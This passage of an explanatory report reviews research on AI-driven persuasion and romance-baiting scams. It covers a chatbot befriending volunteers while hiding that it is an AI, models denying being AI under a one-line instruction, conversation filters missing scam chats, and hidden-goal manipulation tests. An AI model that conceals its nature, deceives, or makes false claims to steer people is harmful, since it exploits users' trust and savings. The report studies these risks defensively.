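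The app result is much weaker. With so few people, the true rate for the AI could be anywhere from about 27% to 65%, and for the human from about 7% to 39%. The paper calls the gap significant but reports no test of it. The result of a test would depend on how many people tried both apps. If all four people who tried the human's app also tried the AI's, then six volunteers obeyed only the AI and none obeyed only the human, a split that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody tried both, the split is ten to four, which would occur by chance about 18% of the time. If even one person obeyed only the human, the probability would exceed the usual 5% limit for significance.

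The requests also differed. The AI had led up to its request with a story about a friend's app, and some people may prefer a productivity app to a puzzle. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers may have taken the request as another study task. The researchers also acknowledge that installing a free app is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

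The experiment is still good evidence that a program can keep up a friendship with educated, heavy users of messaging apps for a week without being found out. We don't know how it would do over three months, or with people who hadn't agreed to text every day.

### Asking the friend whether it is an AI

AI companies generally train their models to admit to being AI, but a single sentence telling a model not to reveal this overrode the training. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five ordinary questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

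Filters that scan messages for harmful content did no better. The researchers had a language model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three companies' filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which are full of threats, but only 2% of the romance-baiting chats. Even those flags were mistakes. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, also by mistake, in one case classing a good-natured remark about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. Filters that check one message at a time miss these scams because each message is friendly. The researchers recommend software that follows a whole conversation and looks for quick intimacy followed by talk of money.

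They also suggest that people give their online friends small puzzles, such as counting tasks, that humans do better than language models. These tests become less useful as the models improve. A trafficked worker would also pass them, and the insiders expected humans to keep handling the final stage, in which the victim loses the money.

### Persuasion without a false identity

Researchers have tested AI's political persuasion on a far larger scale than its ability to build rapport. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to chatbots about 707 political issues. The chatbots didn't pose as anyone. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them with those of people who had no such conversation.

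The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by an estimated 15.9, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best.

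Much of that evidence was wrong. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% when told to concentrate on information. The false claims don't seem to be more persuasive because they are false. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of false claims rose slightly, but it became no more convincing. More likely, a model pressed for more facts runs out of true ones, and people are persuaded by the number of claims.

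People were also bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied. Older studies also found that people are bad at detecting lies, and in these text conversations there was no voice or face to read.

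The 2026 experiments compared chatbots with skilled humans, without telling participants which they had. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI still did better after the debaters were coached against it. But when it had to write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before each reply, it did no better than the coached debaters.

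People preferred the WhatsApp program to its human rival even though it also wrote short, slow messages, so its advantage can't have been producing facts quickly. Its availability and constant interest are likelier explanations, and a human scammer with dozens of conversations would find both hard to match.

### When the choice costs something

A scammer needs people to act, and a changed opinion doesn't always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

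The methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the weakest of eight strategies for getting people to sign (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all of them). Leading people through a series of small commitments, much as a scammer does with a small first investment, did better, at 20.6 points. The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could not rule out a moderate link. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

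AI has also persuaded people to give more money. In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by 21p.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested for harm more directly. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for tests on investments, public policy and health supplements. Some read cards that favoured one option. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In some of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the rest,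 they told it not to deceive.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked bonus money on the choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave bonus money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
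| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows about switching cover only people who started on the other side. In all three subjects, the AI changed people's opinions much more than what they did with their money, and the only statistically significant money result was for investment. Even in that test, participants risked little. In Britain and the United States, they staked an extra £1 or $1 that could double or at worst halve, so many people would take the bet without persuasion.

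Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's policy messages when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they hadn't. These percentages are rough because a second AI model counted the tactics, and it agreed with human raters on only 57% of the difficult cases. On most measures, the model was about as persuasive without the instructions as with them, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. A course on spotting manipulative language would therefore miss most of this influence.

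### What a label changes

A common proposal is to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but the evidence that this makes messages less persuasive is mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated, and one in which people stopped preferring an AI's legal advice to a lawyer's once they knew the source. But rating an argument is different from changing one's mind. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

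Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on a live chatbot. They had 1,500 British adults talk to it about a policy that a campaign was promoting. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" notice before and during the chat, and a third saw the notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it which side to argue for, how to argue, and to conceal its aim.

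| What people saw | Average shift towards the campaign's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" | 13.1 points |
| "AI-generated" and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably failed because 98 to 99% of people knew they were talking to a chatbot even without it. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose worked much better for all 60 policies tested, though half of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained. The policies had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people became better judges or just more suspicious. People who have just read that a chatbot was told to hide its aim may discount its true statements as heavily as its false ones.

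Disclosure may also protect people less from a chatbot's warmth than from its arguments. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers warned people that a chatbot was prone to flattery and agreement. The warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how much people followed its advice. People who saw a warning felt as understood and cared for as those who saw none.

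None of these experiments covers people who believe they have made a human friend, for whom an AI label would be new information. After the WhatsApp study one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," which suggests that the week would have gone differently with a label on the first day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment that points the other way, in which a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. But that partner was supplying arguments, and rapport presumably depends more than argument does on who people think they are talking to.

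### The European disclosure duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to label them. The law firm Reed Smith says enforcement formally began the same day. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm.

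A separate part of the article requires AI-made content to carry marks that software can read. Lawmakers extended the deadline for this to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. They did not extend the deadline for the duty to tell people about chatbots.

The disclosure duty will mostly bind honest companies, whose users generally already know what they are talking to. A syndicate that tells its software to deny being an AI won't add the notice. The law could still help indirectly if it pushes model suppliers to make such denials harder. For political chatbots, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add a duty to disclose the purpose, modelled on EU rules that require political advertisers to name the sponsor. They acknowledge that whoever writes a notice of purpose can lie in it, and want regulators to be able to audit it.

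The AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on volunteers, so experiments will always test something milder than what the ban covers.

### What the AI companies do about it

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified ...". The quoted wording doesn't quantify "substantially". In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. The current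 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The company uses the tests on investments, policy and supplements to help track this. It published early results with the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The tests cover persuasion by a model itself, but not by people who use one to write messages, as the scam compounds do now. They also leave out companionship and romance, which Akbulut and colleagues name as subjects for later work.

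OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the list of severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and left it to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. Each choice has an argument for it. If persuasion leads to disaster only through what particular people do with it, catching those people may work better than measuring the model. But the romance-baiting chats that passed the filters show how little evidence a company may have when it looks for misuse, since nothing in the conversation seems wrong until somebody mentions money.

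### Checking the person and checking the offer

Most of the defences in the earlier cases check whether the caller is who they claim to be. A chatbot that is openly a chatbot passes that check. Participants in Google's investment test knew they were dealing with an AI on an investment platform. The chatbot favoured one of two funds, and more than 60% of those who had preferred the other switched. Calling the platform would only have confirmed that the chatbot was genuine. Participants needed to know its goal, which a code word or familiar number can't reveal.

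A 13-point shift in opinion in an experiment is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could talk people out of their savings. The researchers paid participants to sit through the conversations, whereas most people can close a chat window. Little was at stake in their choices, and where participants had to give up money for good, as in the policy and health tests, the AI was barely more persuasive than a set of cards. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About 4.5 months after the fundraising test, they could detect no effect on a new donation.

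But scammers don't need a lasting change in the average person. They keep in touch every day, so it matters less if the effect fades, and they drop anyone who doesn't respond. If software befriends 100,000 people and persuades one in 10,000 to invest $30,000 each, the scammer collects $300,000. An experiment with 1,500 participants would have about an 86% chance of including nobody who would fall for it, and the researchers would conclude that the method doesn't work. Averages can hide the rare, ruinous cases that make up most of the damage, though experiments can also make persuasion look stronger than it is because the stakes are small and participants are paid for their attention.

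Checking the offer may be more useful to a target than checking the friend. Investing a little and trying to withdraw it is not a reliable test, because scammers expect people to try this and let the first withdrawal through. A firmer rule is never to put money into anything first heard of from someone met online, however long the friendship has lasted and however real the person turns out to be. Someone who followed this rule could keep texting and would at worst miss a good investment. No trial seems to have tested whether people would still follow it after three months of daily messages, when they would need it.
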